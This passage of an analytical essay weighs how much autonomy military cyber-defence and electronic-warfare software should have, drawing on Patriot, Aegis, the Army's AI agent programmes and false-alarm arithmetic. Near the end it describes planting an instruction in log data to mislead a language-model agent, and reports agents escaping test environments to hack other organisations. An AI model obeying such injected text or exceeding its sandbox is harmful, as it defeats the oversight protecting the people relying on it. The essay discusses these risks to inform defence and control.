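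After the Tornado shootdown, commanders tried to add human review. They left Patriot in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that someone could check a target before the system fired. Radar interference then produced a false missile track, and an officer ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare them. The officer did not understand that in automatic mode this order was enough to make the system fire, and the interceptor hit the F-18.

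A military network is more like Patriot's airspace than Safeguard's because attacks arrive among legitimate traffic. Network defenders could copy the Aegis crews' precautions fairly directly, by having new software spend some weeks only recording what it would have done before they allow it to act. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a comparison of Patriot and Aegis by the Georgetown University think tank CSET, concludes that organisations can use the same technology differently, depending on their doctrine and training. A base that bought software with an Aegis-like automatic mode would therefore still need to develop the Aegis crews' habits. The paper also concludes that mishaps remain possible even where efforts to reduce over-reliance on automation succeed.

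The Aegis precedent gives good support to automatic action inside the defender's network, but very little to the counterattack that Work used it to defend. Aegis shoots down the missile, and the equivalent on a network is deleting the malicious program or blocking its traffic. Breaking into the computer that sent the program is more like firing at the missile's apparent launch site, and that computer may belong to a hospital and have been hijacked by the attacker. Aegis crews also have a physical switch, but nobody has one for code already running on a stranger's server.

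### A decision rule, as an illustration

A small calculation shows why the two cases differ. Suppose defensive software raises an alert and can either act at once or wait for a person to review it. Let p be the chance that the alert is real, D the extra damage that a real attack does during the wait, and F the harm of acting on a false alarm. Waiting costs pD on average, and acting at once costs (1 − p)F. Acting at once is therefore better when

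pD > (1 − p)F.

Suppose p = 0.2 and D = 50, in any unit that suits both kinds of harm, such as hours of lost work. Waiting then causes an average harm of 10. If F = 10, acting at once causes an average harm of 8, so the machine should act. If F = 100, acting at once causes an average harm of 80, so the machine should wait. The break-even point is F = 12.5. An alert that is probably false can therefore justify immediate action if a mistake would do little harm.

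Isolating an office computer usually has a low F, because somebody can reconnect it. Striking an outside server changes all three quantities. F is larger and harder to estimate, because the defender doesn't know what else the server does. The chance of being right, p, is lower, because the attack must be real and the server must also be the right target. If the probability that the attack is real is 0.9, and the probability that the server is the right target given a real attack is 0.5, then p is 0.45. D is smaller, because the defender can isolate its own computers first, which stops most of the damage that a delay would otherwise allow.

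The numbers in this example are invented but plausible. If p = 0.9, D = 50 and F = 10 for isolation, the expected harm is 45 from waiting and 1 from acting. If p = 0.45, D = 5 and F = 100 for the strike, the expected harm is about 2 from waiting and 55 from acting. Good automatic isolation therefore weakens the case for an automatic counterattack, though people often argue for both on the grounds of speed.

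The rule assumes that reviewers catch every false alarm. If they catch only a share c, the rest still cause harm, and acting at once is better when pD > c(1 − p)F. In the example with F = 100, waiting is better only if reviewers catch more than one false alarm in eight. Below that, the delay causes more damage than review prevents. But the rule compares only acting now with acting after review. When review is that poor and a mistake that harmful, it may be best not to let the software take the action at all.

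Some risks are also hard to see in an average. Copies of the same software can all make the same mistake at once, so F has to include the harm of isolating a thousand computers as well as one. An attacker who learns the rule can stage false alarms to make the defender shut down its own base. For autonomous weapons, *Army of None* proposes asking how much damage a failure could do and whether people could live with it. This is a useful check on the calculation, because multiplying an intolerable loss by a small probability can make it look acceptable.

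### Objections and replies

One objection is that defensive actions are not always reversible. In 2024 a faulty update from CrowdStrike, a security company, crashed computers and grounded airlines, as Lohn recalls. The product was defensive and ran on its customers' own machines. Dowse warned that cutting off or shutting down military systems in response to a cyber threat could have significant consequences, since commanders may use them to make life-or-death decisions. A supporter of the defence-only view can reply by narrowing it, for instance by letting the software quarantine a suspicious file but not delete it, and isolate laptops but not the fuel server. This is a good reply, but it means that being defensive is not what makes an action suitable for autonomy.

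Critics of human review complain instead that much of it is nominal. A 2026 opinion piece in The Cipher Brief argues that reviewers who can't check a machine's reasoning end up approving whatever it proposes, so review delays the force without removing the risk. One of its examples, which doesn't involve AI, is Microsoft's use of engineers in China to maintain American government cloud systems. Because Pentagon rules restricted foreigners' access, Microsoft hired "digital escorts" in the United States to enter the engineers' changes. The escorts were less skilled than the engineers and often did not understand what they were entering.

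Routine also makes operators less attentive. Military Times' *The military's fabled human in the loop for AI is dangerously misleading* (2026) describes a medical machine that halted so often, with such unhelpful error messages, that its operators got used to pressing a key to continue. One operator restarted it several times and unknowingly gave repeated overdoses. Hawley found much the same weakness in Patriot, where officials thought little more than "a warm body" at the controls met the requirement for "positive human control". In Hawley's experience, an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automated.

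This evidence is strong, but it does not show that machines should act alone whenever review is poor. The Cipher Brief offers two remedies. The first is to slow the system or narrow its task until a person can review it properly, and the second is to admit that the decision is autonomous and design the controls accordingly. The decision rule suggests using the second for isolating laptops, where dropping a meaningless approval step loses nothing, and the first for a strike on someone else's server, where the force should ensure proper review even if it misses some opportunities.

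Real review can make a defence too slow. After the F-18 was lost, the Air Force allowed Patriot crews to fire only with its specific approval, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for that, and Hawley judged that the order in effect removed Patriot from combat. Luckily, Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles. A network defence would lose much less by waiting for approval to counterattack, because it could isolate computers and block traffic in the meantime.

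The hardest objection to limiting autonomy to defence is that adversaries may not do the same. The Cipher Brief warns that an adversary that removes people from its decisions will operate at machine speed, while a country that keeps them will operate at human speed. It cites the Zero Day Clock, an industry tracker of the average time between the disclosure of a software flaw and the first observed attack that uses it. That average fell to a year around 2021, a month in 2025, and a week and then a day in 2026.

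These figures make a strong case for faster defence but are much less relevant to offence. The Cipher Brief's main cyber example is a defensive one, a software fix that waits for human approval. If an enemy attacks at machine speed, D rises for the defender and the rule favours more automatic isolation and repair, but attacking the enemy's networks faster would not repair the defender's own.

A government that limits autonomy to defence still gives up some advantage in offence. An attacker's software may reach a network with no outside link, where it can't receive instructions, or find an opening that closes before a person can respond. Automated defences will probably make such openings shorter, which is also why the British official DW wants autonomous attack tools. Lohn doubts that anyone knows how often human decision-making limits an attacker. Until someone measures this, the size of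 the advantage will remain unknown.

### Reversibility and containment as an alternative line

The Cipher Brief proposes separating reversible from irreversible actions and contained from uncontained effects. For some actions a base's software might take, these distinctions do not match the division between defence and offence.

| Action | Purpose | Can people undo it? | Are the effects contained? |
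|---|---|---|---|
| Isolate an office laptop | Defensive | Yes | Yes |
| Wipe an infected server | Defensive | Only with a good backup | Usually |
| Cut off the server for fuel orders | Defensive | The connection, but not a missed delivery | No, ships and aircraft depend on it |
| Delete files on a rented server abroad | Defensive | Not by the defender | Unknown |
| Block an enemy headquarters' website for an hour | Offensive | Largely | If nothing else shares the server |

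In some cases, American decisions about autonomy in physical weapons have depended more on how well the weapon's effects could be contained than on whether its purpose was defensive or offensive. Work (2021), in *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities*, contrasts two weapons. CAPTOR, which the Navy fielded in 1979, was a mine anchored in deep water that released a torpedo when it detected the sound of a hostile submarine. Nobody could undo a sinking, but Work considered the risk of a mistaken attack extremely low because there were no civilians at that depth, the mine ignored surface ships, and friendly submarine crews knew which areas to avoid. LOCAAS was a small flying weapon that could search 62 square miles for missile launchers. It passed its tests, but the Pentagon never fielded it because leaders feared that the risk of hitting the wrong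 target would grow with the area and length of the search.

Autonomy in fielded weapons has never been purely defensive either. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) lists Harpy-class loitering munitions, as well as the defensive systems Phalanx, Aegis and Patriot, among the weapons that can attack under defined conditions without a person firing each shot.

Reversibility and containment are therefore better tests than ownership of how much harm a machine's mistake would do, but they are harder to apply. A commander can usually tell who owns a network, but may not discover that an action was irreversible until it has done harm, such as when a delivery fails to arrive. On a foreign network, the commander can rarely check either property. Ownership is still useful evidence because both properties are easier to establish on the commander's own network, though owning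 the network doesn't guarantee either.

Commanders could combine the two approaches by letting software act alone only on systems that the military controls, and only where it has established beforehand that the action is reversible and its effects contained. A person would decide everything else. *Governing Machine-speed Cyber Defence* (Yazdinejad, Karimipour and Nathwani, 2026) recommends explicit thresholds for human intervention and records that let others audit what the machine did. It also recommends coordination across borders, because even defensive measures can have consequences in other countries.

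Ownership also matters when the software does no damage. If it only copies a file from a rented server in France, France may still object that the intrusion violated its sovereignty.

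## Automated response inside a military's own networks

Software already blocks a great deal of hostile activity on American military networks without human approval. *Army Endpoint Security Solution AESS 2.0* (2025), a summary by the contractor ECS of its own work, reports that the service protecting the US Army's desktop computers and servers blocks 1.5 million malicious events a month on 750,000 machines. That is more than one every two seconds, too many for people to approve individually. Many are probably routine, such as a known virus in an email attachment. Officers are much less sure about letting software cut off a server, reset a commander's password or repair a program during an operation that depends on it.

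### From sensor data to recovery

The chain starts with sensors, most of which are programs that record what happens on a network. *Toward Intelligent Autonomous Agents for Cyber Defense* (Kott, Thomas and colleagues, 2018), the report of a NATO workshop in Prague, lists five kinds of data that a defensive agent could use. Four describe the machines: network traffic, event logs, hardware readings such as processor load, and records of what the operating system is doing. The fifth is information about the mission. At the naval base, the technical data might show one computer contacting forty others in a minute. Only the mission data would show that one of the forty is being used to arrange fuel for a ship that sails tonight. Someone usually has to enter that information and keep it up to date.

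Detection software searches these records for signs of an attack. It can look for signatures, which are known patterns such as a particular malicious file, or for unusual behaviour. Kott and colleagues found that signature detection was far more common because it takes less computing, though it produces false alarms and depends on knowing the attack beforehand. Some newer malware has no stable signature. *AI-Enabled Cyberspace Operations*, a review of research on attack and defence, describes PromptLock, a demonstration program from New York University that has a language model write new malicious code each time it runs. Defenders can catch such a program by its behaviour, but much unusual behaviour is innocent.

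Sensors and detectors run without human approval, and some also select which parts of a network to monitor. The U.S. Army's *Forging the Future* describes a tool that automatically directs monitoring software to particular areas of a network. The prototype detected malicious activity with an 87% success rate.

The next step is to judge whether an alert is real and what to do about it, and people still do much of this. Brandon Pugh, the principal cyber adviser to the secretary of the Army, said in April 2026 that the Army was "fantastic at leveraging AI for detection" but now wanted agents that could respond too. In August, Wayne Sok, who manages the Army's defensive cyber products, said that the Army was still analysing and responding to threats at human speed.

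The mildest response is for a firewall, which filters traffic between networks, to refuse connections from a suspicious address. A mistaken block keeps someone from loading a web page or delays a message until the block ends. Isolating a machine stops a malicious program from spreading further, but it also interrupts whatever the machine was doing for other people.

The intruder at the naval base has a stolen password and could log in again from another computer, so isolation would not be enough. Resetting the password shuts out the intruder, but it also shuts out the password's owner until that person gets a new one. A reset can do more harm when the password belongs to a program, since every service that relies on the program may stop.

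Patching repairs the flaw that let the attacker in, and defenders have less and less time to do it. *AI-Enabled Cyberspace Operations* describes Auto Exploit, which two Israeli researchers, Nahman Khayet and Efi Weiss, used to turn public descriptions of 14 software flaws into working attacks. Many took 15 to 30 minutes and cost about a dollar each. But a hurried patch can break the program it was meant to protect, and there may be nobody left who knows how an old military system will react.

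Defenders can also deceive intruders with decoys, such as a fake server or a file of invented passwords. Legitimate users have no reason to touch a decoy, so decoys rarely disrupt their work, and an alert from a decoy is more likely to indicate a real intrusion than one from ordinary traffic. This makes decoys a promising place to start automating responses.

Recovery means restoring files, reconnecting machines and making sure the intruder has gone. Software can lift a temporary block when it expires. Reconnecting a server takes more judgement, because doing it too early can let the malicious program back in.

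People often carry out responses by hand even where the rules for them already exist. US Cyber Command requires military networks to adopt stricter settings as the threat grows, under a scheme called Cyber Protection Condition. *Towards Centralized Orchestration of Cyber Protection Condition (CPCON)* (2025) describes administrators' use of the scheme as largely manual, inconsistent and prone to error. The paper presents a prototype that sends out the settings from one place, isolates infected parts of a network and checks that each order took effect. The software would mostly carry out a human decision faster and more reliably.

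### Why most alerts are false

The following example uses invented numbers. Suppose that a network produces a million events a day, such as logins and file transfers, and that 10 of them are real attacks. A detector catches 99% of the attacks and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless events. It therefore raises about 10 true alerts a day (0.99 × 10 = 9.9) and about 1,000 false ones (0.001 × 999,990). The chance that any one alert is real is

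9.9 / (9.9 + 1,000) ≈ 0.0098,

or about 1%. The detector is rarely wrong about any single event, but there are so many harmless events that its few mistakes about them far outnumber the attacks.

Under the decision rule pD > (1 − p)F, immediate action is then worthwhile only if the damage from delay, D, exceeds about 100 times the harm of a wrongful action, F. If a wrongful action only makes someone log in again and wastes a minute, the delay must do more than about 100 minutes' worth of damage. If wrongly isolating the fuel server wastes ten hours of work, the threshold rises to about 1,000 hours.

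Spending five minutes on each of the day's alerts would take analysts 84 hours, or more than ten people working eight-hour shifts, and 99 of every 100 alerts would be false alarms. Analysts may start to dismiss alerts out of habit, much as the operators of the faulty medical machine kept pressing the key to continue.

Defenders are also busy with other work during an attack. *AI-Enabled Cyberspace Operations* describes Locked Shields 2019, a two-day exercise in which 24 teams from 30 countries defended simulated national infrastructure. Participants rated the difficulty at 4.3 out of 5 and the workload at 3.9. The Swedish team used more than 20 chat channels to coordinate, and every team had to keep writing reports on schedule however heavy the attacks were. Those attacks were slower than the ones AI has since made possible.

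Changing the detection rate would hardly affect the share of alerts that are real. At 87%, the Army prototype's rate, the example gives 8.7 true alerts instead of 9.9, and about 1% of all alerts are still real. Reducing false alarms makes a much larger difference. The simplest way is to require stronger evidence before the software acts, though it will then miss more attacks. The figures below are also invented.

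| Evidence required | Attacks detected | Harmless events flagged | True alerts a day | False alerts a day | Chance an alert is real | D must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 99% | 0.1% | 9.9 | 1,000 | 1% | About 100 × F |
| Moderate | 95% | 0.01% | 9.5 | 100 | 9% | About 11 × F |
| Strong | 80% | 0.001% | 8 | 10 | 44% | 1.25 × F |

A commander can choose different rows for different actions. The software could block a connection on weak evidence but isolate a server only on strong evidence, and leave the alerts in between to analysts.

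Two detectors can do better than one if they make different mistakes. If both detectors in the example had the first row's error rates and erred independently, they would agree on about 9.8 real attacks and one false alarm a day, so about 91% of joint alerts would be real. In practice, their errors are seldom independent. The administrator's urgent backup, for example, will trigger both a detector that monitors the network and one that monitors the disk.

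A military also has no ready record of its own false alarm rate. Kott and colleagues note that data from working networks is almost always incomplete and lacks labels showing which events were attacks. A vendor can measure a product's false alarm rate on a test network where the attacks are known, but the real network will have different traffic and probably a different share of attacks. A trial period like the Aegis crews' would help, provided analysts check a sample of the software's recorded decisions.

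### The Army's exercise of April 2026

On 27 April 2026 the U.S. Army invited senior executives from 14 companies to the Pentagon to discuss how much of this work AI agents could take over. The Army's *Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense* (2026) describes the half-day event, AI TTX 2.0, which the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American policy organisation, helped design and moderate. The companies included Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and CrowdStrike.

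The scenario was a crisis in the Indo-Pacific in 2027 that had grown into a cyber war against American military networks. An adversary was using AI to launch wave after wave of attacks, which adapted to the Army's defences arguably faster than people could respond. The executives had to suggest existing products that would help, and to deal with the Army's unevenly modernised mix of old and new network equipment. That mix complicates automation, because a command that safely isolates a new laptop might crash an old controller.

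Breaking Defense's *Army plans fast follow-up to AI cyber wargame with industry* reports that the exercise was a seminar and did not simulate the fighting blow by blow. Each executive proposed ways to handle the crisis, then took questions from officers and officials. The exercise gave no definitive answers, and it couldn't have measured whether agents would have stopped the attacks. Many of the participants also sell automated defences, so their support for automation would prove little. But Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, the head of Army Cyber Command, wrote down 19 points to work on, none of which was a product.

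Two days later, Pugh asked reporters, "Should the degree of human involvement vary based on the situation we're in?" He suggested that the Army might accept more risk during a conflict than in peacetime.

The false-alarm arithmetic is a reason to answer yes even if commanders are no more willing to take risks. If war raises the number of real attacks in the example from 10 a day to 1,000, and the detector works as well as before, it will produce 990 true alerts and about 1,000 false ones a day. About half of the alerts are then real, so D only has to exceed F, rather than 100 times F. War probably also makes delay more damaging.

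But wrongly isolating the fuel server also does more harm in wartime, when ships need to sail. And an enemy that keeps adapting its attacks may get past the detector more often, which would lower the number of true alerts. So a commander might reasonably give the software more freedom with laptops during a war while keeping the peacetime rule for the fuel server.

Eubank thought the command's biggest lesson was that it needed to determine how much risk to accept from agents. He told his staff that they probably needed to work out a "risk acceptance continuum", a scale from little machine freedom to a great deal. The scale would fit naturally into the Cyber Protection Conditions, which already determine when administrators tighten settings and could also determine which actions software may take alone. The NATO workshop had expected a similar tool, a standard classification of agents that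 would let a military admit only certain classes to a given system. However, a commander might move up the scale too late, as with any setting that is changed for wartime.

Pugh asked how agents could "do a response action", which could cause confusion because American doctrine reserves that term for defensive actions outside the military's own networks. He almost certainly meant it in the everyday sense of stopping a breach. According to Axios' *Army turns to tech giants to map out AI cyber defenses*, officials said the exercise was about securing the Army's networks, not using AI offensively. But a scale of acceptable risk would have to make clear which meaning applies.

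The participants also discussed which processes the Army could eventually automate completely, and how defenders might lure and manipulate an enemy's agents. Eubank wanted AI to do more than assist people. Otherwise, he told reporters, "we're going to be more behind than we believe".

### Task Force Lexington's agents

Army Cyber Command had begun building its own agents in the same month. DefenseScoop's *Army cyber chief reveals AI task force building agents to ‘hunt’* describes Task Force Lexington, a group of about eight to ten soldiers and civilians that the command set up in April 2026. In about 45 days, the group created and trained agents that imitated human work. By August, the command had 17 "agentic mission elements" searching the Defense Department's network every day. It also had agents that attacked its own systems to test them.

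Each agent fills a job that a person in the cyber force could hold, such as data engineer or host analyst, who examines individual computers for signs of intrusion. In AFCEA's *The 'Delicate Dance' of Balancing Speed, Scale and Risk in Agentic AI*, Eubank explains that an agent has a job qualification record and is trained to the same standard as a person. It is then used on a mission while someone watches. If it makes a mistake, people show it the right way and it is retrained.

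A command that models its agents on human jobs can reuse the limits on those jobs, since an agent that works as a host analyst needs only a host analyst's access. Instructors know roughly how a soldier who passes a qualification test will behave in a new situation, but they know much less about how an agent that passes will behave. Kott and colleagues expected autonomous agents to introduce new classes of errors into critical systems, and warned that existing procedures for limiting human error would have to change to deal with them.

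By October 2026 the task force had mapped out agents for every role in a Cyber Protection Team, a unit that defends military networks, according to *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (2026). The agents start in a sandbox, and people check their work and retrain them. Over time, people have let the agents work on the Army's part of the real network, and the command loosens their restrictions as they learn. Documents described in Biddle's *The Army Wants to Sic AI Agents on Its Enemies* (2026) indicate that the same command also wants agents that attack adversaries.

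Ceder (2026), in *US Army Cyber Command charts course for human-AI equilibrium*, reports that staff at the command watch AI agents do routine tasks, and a governance board then decides which tasks still need a person involved. The board would need to review an agent again whenever it is retrained, since its behavior may have changed.

In the same week Eubank said that "all work right now is safeguarded human-in-the-loop". He must have meant only the agents' work, because the Army's older protective software blocks files without human approval. Even for the agents, the phrase may not mean that a person approves each action. Ceder reports that every team of agents checked in with its human team daily, and in August Eubank had described people as both "in and on the loop".

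A daily check gives people only weak control over agents this fast. Eubank said that an agent could finish in two days what had taken an analytics support officer six months. At that rate, an agent produces about three months of one officer's work between checks, more than anyone could review in a morning. Incomplete review matters little if the agents only search the network and report what they find, leaving people to decide what to do, but it would matter a great deal if they could also isolate machines.

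Eubank's remarks in August suggest that the agents mostly could not act on their own authority. "We have not turned any agents loose to assume risk on their own behalf," he said. In October he added that none had yet strayed. That record is mildly encouraging, but it covers about six months of narrow tasks under close supervision, so it is weak evidence of how the agents would behave if the command relaxed that supervision.

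### Project Griffin

The April exercise also produced a programme for buying automated defences from industry. According to AFCEA's *The Army Seeks Solutions To Respond Agentically to Cyber Threats*, Pugh's office identified about 20 possible capabilities and narrowed them to three projects. One would use agents to assess the security of the Army's network and its suppliers. Another would extend Panoptic Junction, an existing system that identifies threats, so that it could act on them and possibly use agents to deceive intruders. The third, Project Griffin, is the most relevant to machine decisions because it would respond to attacks automatically.

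Griffin's central component is the Intelligent Response and Orchestration Node, or IRON. Intelligence Community News' *Army seeks Project Griffin* summarises what the Army asked companies for in August 2026. IRON would take in alerts from many sources almost as they happen and separate real threats from false alarms. When the evidence passed a set threshold, it would isolate a computer, block traffic or take some other defensive action. It would send its commands through the Army's existing security tools and open or update a service ticket for every action so that people could check it later.

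DefenseScoop's *Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won’t run up token costs* describes the controls required for IRON. Administrators must be able to set, change and audit the "confidence thresholds" that determine how strong a response IRON may make, much like using different rows of the table above for different actions. IRON's commands fall into seven functions, from temporary firewall blocks to patching. A "master kill switch" must stop pending autonomous actions at the higher response levels within seconds, and an "undo" function must reverse commands the agents have issued.

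The undo function only helps with reversible actions, and the kill switch only helps while an action is still pending. The Army might therefore add a short delay before the most serious actions, perhaps thirty seconds in which an officer can object. That would put a person on the loop for those actions, but it would also give an attacker thirty more seconds.

The Army has left open how much its agents will be allowed to do on their own. Pugh said in August that they would respond together with a human operator "or perhaps in the future, even autonomously", and acknowledged that this raised questions of policy and law. The Army is therefore buying software that can act alone before deciding whether to let it. This makes some sense, because the Army can test the software while people still approve its actions. But once the software is in place, expanding its permissions will only require changing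 a setting, and commanders will be under pressure to do so as alerts accumulate.

More than 100 companies applied. In late October the Army announced that it had chosen Amazon Web Services and World Wide Technology for a pilot worth $2.6 million in total (Harper, 2026, *Army taps AWS and WWT to boost AI-enabled cybersecurity initiative*). That comes to about $3.50 for each of the 750,000 machines that ECS protects, so Griffin is still closer to an experiment than to a new Army-wide defence. A separate unit of Army Cyber Command, Task Force Secure, will run it.

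The Pentagon has since turned its attention to the people who would supervise such systems. On 17 November, *Pentagon elevates AI as a ‘fundamental requirement’ for cybersecurity staff training* (Vincent, 2026) reported on a senior official's plans for the cyber workforce. Such training could make human review more useful if it teaches staff to recognise when an agent is wrong as well as how to use one.

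### How automated defence fails

Isolating the wrong system can do more damage than the attack, even when the alert is real. In January 2009 the French navy quarantined its internal network after Conficker infected it. According to press reports at the time, some naval aircraft could not take off because they could not download their flight plans. People decided on the quarantine, and they may have been right. But software with no information about the day's flying could not have taken the effect on flights into account. The mission data that Kott and colleagues list therefore seems at least as important for a safe automatic response as better detection.

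An automated response to a false alarm can itself disable machines. In April 2010 an update caused McAfee's antivirus software to misidentify an essential Windows file as a virus. The software quarantined the file on many Windows XP computers, which then crashed or kept restarting. An undo function might not have helped much, because a computer that keeps restarting can't reliably receive the command.

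An attacker can also cause such failures deliberately. Many networks lock an account after several wrong passwords, so anyone who knows an officer's username can lock that officer out by repeatedly entering wrong ones. The Conficker worm did this to some of its victims, apparently as a side effect of trying to guess passwords. Similarly, an attacker who can make hostile traffic appear to come from a base's fuel supplier could cause a firewall that blocks suspicious addresses to block the supplier.

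Staged false alarms also make the decision rule's averages unreliable, because those averages are calculated as if errors occurred at random. The attacker can trigger as many false alarms as needed and time them for the hour before a raid.

A force can limit the damage by capping the number of machines that software may isolate in an hour, or by listing vital systems that it may never isolate without approval. A cap might stop the software halfway through containing a real outbreak, and an intruder who discovers the list will try to hide on the listed machines. The list still seems worthwhile, since there are few enough vital machines for people to watch closely.

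Software that has learned from past attacks may also fail when attackers change tactics. *AI-Enabled Cyberspace Operations* finds this weakness in defences trained by reinforcement learning, in which software improves by trial and error against a score, although they can contain intrusions at machine speed. Attackers can sometimes trick this software into treating a failing defence as a working one. The review drew on article abstracts rather than full texts, so it is better evidence that researchers have found the problem than of how often it occurs. The problem is especially worrying in the Army's 2027 scenario, in which the adversary's attacks adapt constantly. Defenders would need to keep testing such software against new simulated attacks after putting it into service.

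The agents are attractive targets, because anyone who takes control of an agent that can isolate any computer on the base gains the same power. Sok warned that the Army would make its position worse if it had many vulnerable agents moving around its network. An intruder can attack agents through the data they read. An agent built on a language model may have to examine log entries, and an intruder can influence what those contain, for example by trying to log in with a username that is an instruction to ignore the intrusion. A well-built agent would treat that text only as evidence, but language models do not always distinguish evidence from instructions. The participants in the April exercise were interested in manipulating an enemy's agents, and an enemy could try the same techniques on the Army's. Eubank said then that the Army was at a very early stage of working out how to defend the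 AI it used.

An agent may also exceed its orders without an attacker's help. Earlier in 2026, several AI companies disclosed that their agents had broken out of test environments and hacked other organisations. In one case, an OpenAI model attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Sok called that incident a "reality check" and pointed out that nobody had intended it. Army Cyber Command has avoided commercial frontier models for Task Force Lexington, though Eubank attributed this to their cost and a lack of AI governance. A smaller model with less access can do less damage but may be easier to fool.

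Kott and colleagues discuss several safeguards, including exhaustive testing and having three different agents vote on each action. Voting protects against one agent making an error or being captured, provided the three don't share the same flaw. For weapons, they suggest physically separating the lethal functions so that even a rogue agent can't reach them. A naval base could separate the controls for its fuel pumps in the same way, but those controls would then have no automatic defence.

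Agents are hardest to supervise away from a base. Those on ships and vehicles will often lose their connection, so a kill switch at headquarters may not work when needed. The crew could have its own switch, but a small crew in combat may have nobody free to watch the agent. In that case, the officers who install the agent have to decide before departure which systems it may touch, and it may be weeks before anyone can change that decision.

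## Automated jamming and protection in electronic warfare

A ship's electronic warfare equipment has to act alone because the crew cannot react fast enough. This differs from the case of an AI agent on the ship, which may have to act alone because nobody ashore can reach it. Engineers automated much of electronic warfare decades ago, and officials who hesitate over agents on networks mostly accept this automation.

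### From a received pulse to a countermeasure

When a combat aircraft comes within range of an air-defence radar, its antennas pick up the radar's pulses along with signals from friendly radars, airports and phone masts. Software sorts the pulses into groups that probably come from the same transmitter, then classifies each group by its frequency, the length of its pulses, the interval between them and the way the beam moves. A beam that sweeps past every few seconds is probably searching, while one that stays on the aircraft may be guiding a missile.

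The system then chooses a countermeasure. It can drown the radar's echoes in noise or send false ones. To make a false echo, the jammer records a radar pulse and transmits a copy slightly late. The radar calculates distance from the time an echo takes to return, so each extra microsecond makes the aircraft appear 150 metres further away. If the jammer lengthens the delay a little with each pulse, the radar follows the false echo away from the aircraft and is left with no target when the jammer stops transmitting.

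Finally, the system checks whether the countermeasure worked. This is difficult because nobody on the aircraft can see the radar's screen, so the software has to infer success from what the radar does next. If the beam goes back to searching, the jamming probably worked. The jammer also has to take brief pauses, because its own transmission would otherwise drown out the radar signal it is monitoring.

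Electronic protection has a similar cycle. A radio detects interference, works out which frequencies the enemy is jamming, moves to a clear one and checks that messages get through.

### Known signals and new ones

The older way to choose a countermeasure is to look up the signal in a library of known radars. Specialists record foreign radars, work out a response to each, and load the library into the aircraft before it flies. The US Air Force set up the 350th Spectrum Warfare Wing in 2021 partly to keep these libraries current. The F-15E fighters that began arriving at RAF Lakenheath in England in January 2025 with a new electronic warfare suite, EPAWSS, still depend on them.

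A library has the same advantage as the rules an Aegis crew writes, because a commander can find out before the mission how the jammer will respond to each signal in it. But the library may have no entry for a radar that has changed its signal, which modern radars can do in software. Armed forces also avoid using some radar settings in peacetime so that nobody can record them. When a signal isn't in the library, the software may find no match, or it may match the signal to the wrong entry and use a countermeasure that does nothing.

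DARPA started two programmes to counter unfamiliar signals. Behavioral Learning for Adaptive Electronic Warfare, begun in 2010, targeted radio communications, and Adaptive Radar Countermeasures, begun in 2012, targeted radars. Both aimed to move this work from the laboratory, where it could take months, to equipment in the field. The radar programme's software was meant to pick out an unknown signal, judge the threat, generate a countermeasure and assess the result from the radar's behaviour. In 2018 the US Navy hired Northrop Grumman to bring similar machine learning to the EA-18G Growler, its main jamming aircraft. How much any jammer now in service learns during a flight is mostly secret, so public sources cover these programmes' aims better than their results.

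Electronic warfare suits machine learning in one respect. As Atherton (2018) points out in *To understand autonomous weapons think about electronic warfare*, forces can capture, record and study signals in a way they can't with most battlefield information. But a learning jammer is supposed to handle signals that are missing from those recordings. Jules Hurst, in a collection from the Modern War Institute (2025), warns that algorithms identify patterns reliably only in conditions like those of their training. Hurst cites a Google algorithm that recognised vehicles on the road but made startling errors once they were overturned. A jammer could fail similarly against a radar that behaves unlike any in its training data, and it might not detect the failure.

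### How little time there is

Radar pulses travel at the speed of light, about 300,000 km a second. For a target 30 km away, the round trip takes

2 × 30 km ÷ 300,000 km/s = 0.0002 s,

or 200 microseconds. A person needs roughly 0.2 seconds to react to even a simple signal, which is 1,000 times longer. A radar that sends 2,000 pulses a second will have sent 400 of them in that time, and a convincing false echo needs the right delay for every one.

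In 2018, after leaving the Pentagon, Bob Work told Atherton that humans "just won't be able to keep up with" systems that constantly scan the spectrum and jam where they can, and he expected machines to fight each other.

Work is clearly right about the timing of pulses, but other jamming decisions allow more time. A missile flying at 1 km a second takes 30 seconds to cover the same 30 km, which is too short for a pilot to design a countermeasure but long enough to switch the jammer on or off. A commander has days to decide whether to jam a particular radar in next week's raid. So a person can approve the target and the period while the machine works out the signals on its own. Work's constantly scanning systems would also choose their own targets, and pulse timing alone doesn't justify that.

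Officials accept autonomy here not only for its speed but also because the target is equipment and the effect is usually non-lethal. Horowitz explains that the Pentagon exempted non-lethal systems from the extra senior review because its ordinary reviews were enough to ensure their safety. The same article gives a rule of thumb that the "cleaner" the battlefield, the easier it is to imagine an autonomous weapon working well. But the radio spectrum near a city is far from clean, because airports, hospitals and phone networks also use it.

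### Three uses

A machine may change the frequency its own side uses, jam a missile's seeker (the sensor that guides it to its target), or suppress an air-defence radar so that bombers can pass. The three tasks involve similar signal processing, but they differ in how long people have to decide and in the consequences of a mistake.

| Use | Time to decide whether to act | Likely cost of a mistake | What people can settle beforehand |
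|---|---|---|---|
| Change one's own frequency | A fraction of a second | A moment's lost contact | Which frequencies the radio may use |
| Jam a missile's seeker | Seconds | The missile hits something else, or the jamming disrupts friendly equipment | When the jammer may run automatically |
| Suppress a radar for a raid | Hours or days | Civilian or friendly users lose service, or the bombers fly into a working defence | Which radar, where and for how long |

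Changing frequency is the easiest to accept because it affects only friendly radios. The harm of acting on a false alarm, F in the decision rule for network alerts, is very low. However, the radios must change together, because one that changes alone loses contact with the others.

Jamming a missile's seeker is a defensive form of electronic attack that does not harm the people who launched the missile, but a missile that loses its target may lock on to another. On 25 May 1982, during the Falklands War, Argentine aircraft fired Exocet missiles at a group of British ships. HMS Ambuscade drew the missiles away with chaff, a cloud of metallic strips that reflects radar. The missiles then hit the container ship Atlantic Conveyor, which had no chaff, and twelve people died. People fired Ambuscade's chaff, but an automatic system designed to protect only its own ship could do the same thing faster,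 so the ships in a group would need to coordinate their countermeasures beforehand.

Before a planned raid, a person has time to approve the jamming target. Once the raid starts, the radar's crew may change its settings, and the jammer then needs as much freedom to adapt its signal as it would against a missile. A commander could grant that freedom for one radar and twenty minutes. The jamming disables the radar only temporarily, but it would be odd to call it mild for that reason when it lets bombers do permanent damage.

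### The exemption for electronic attack

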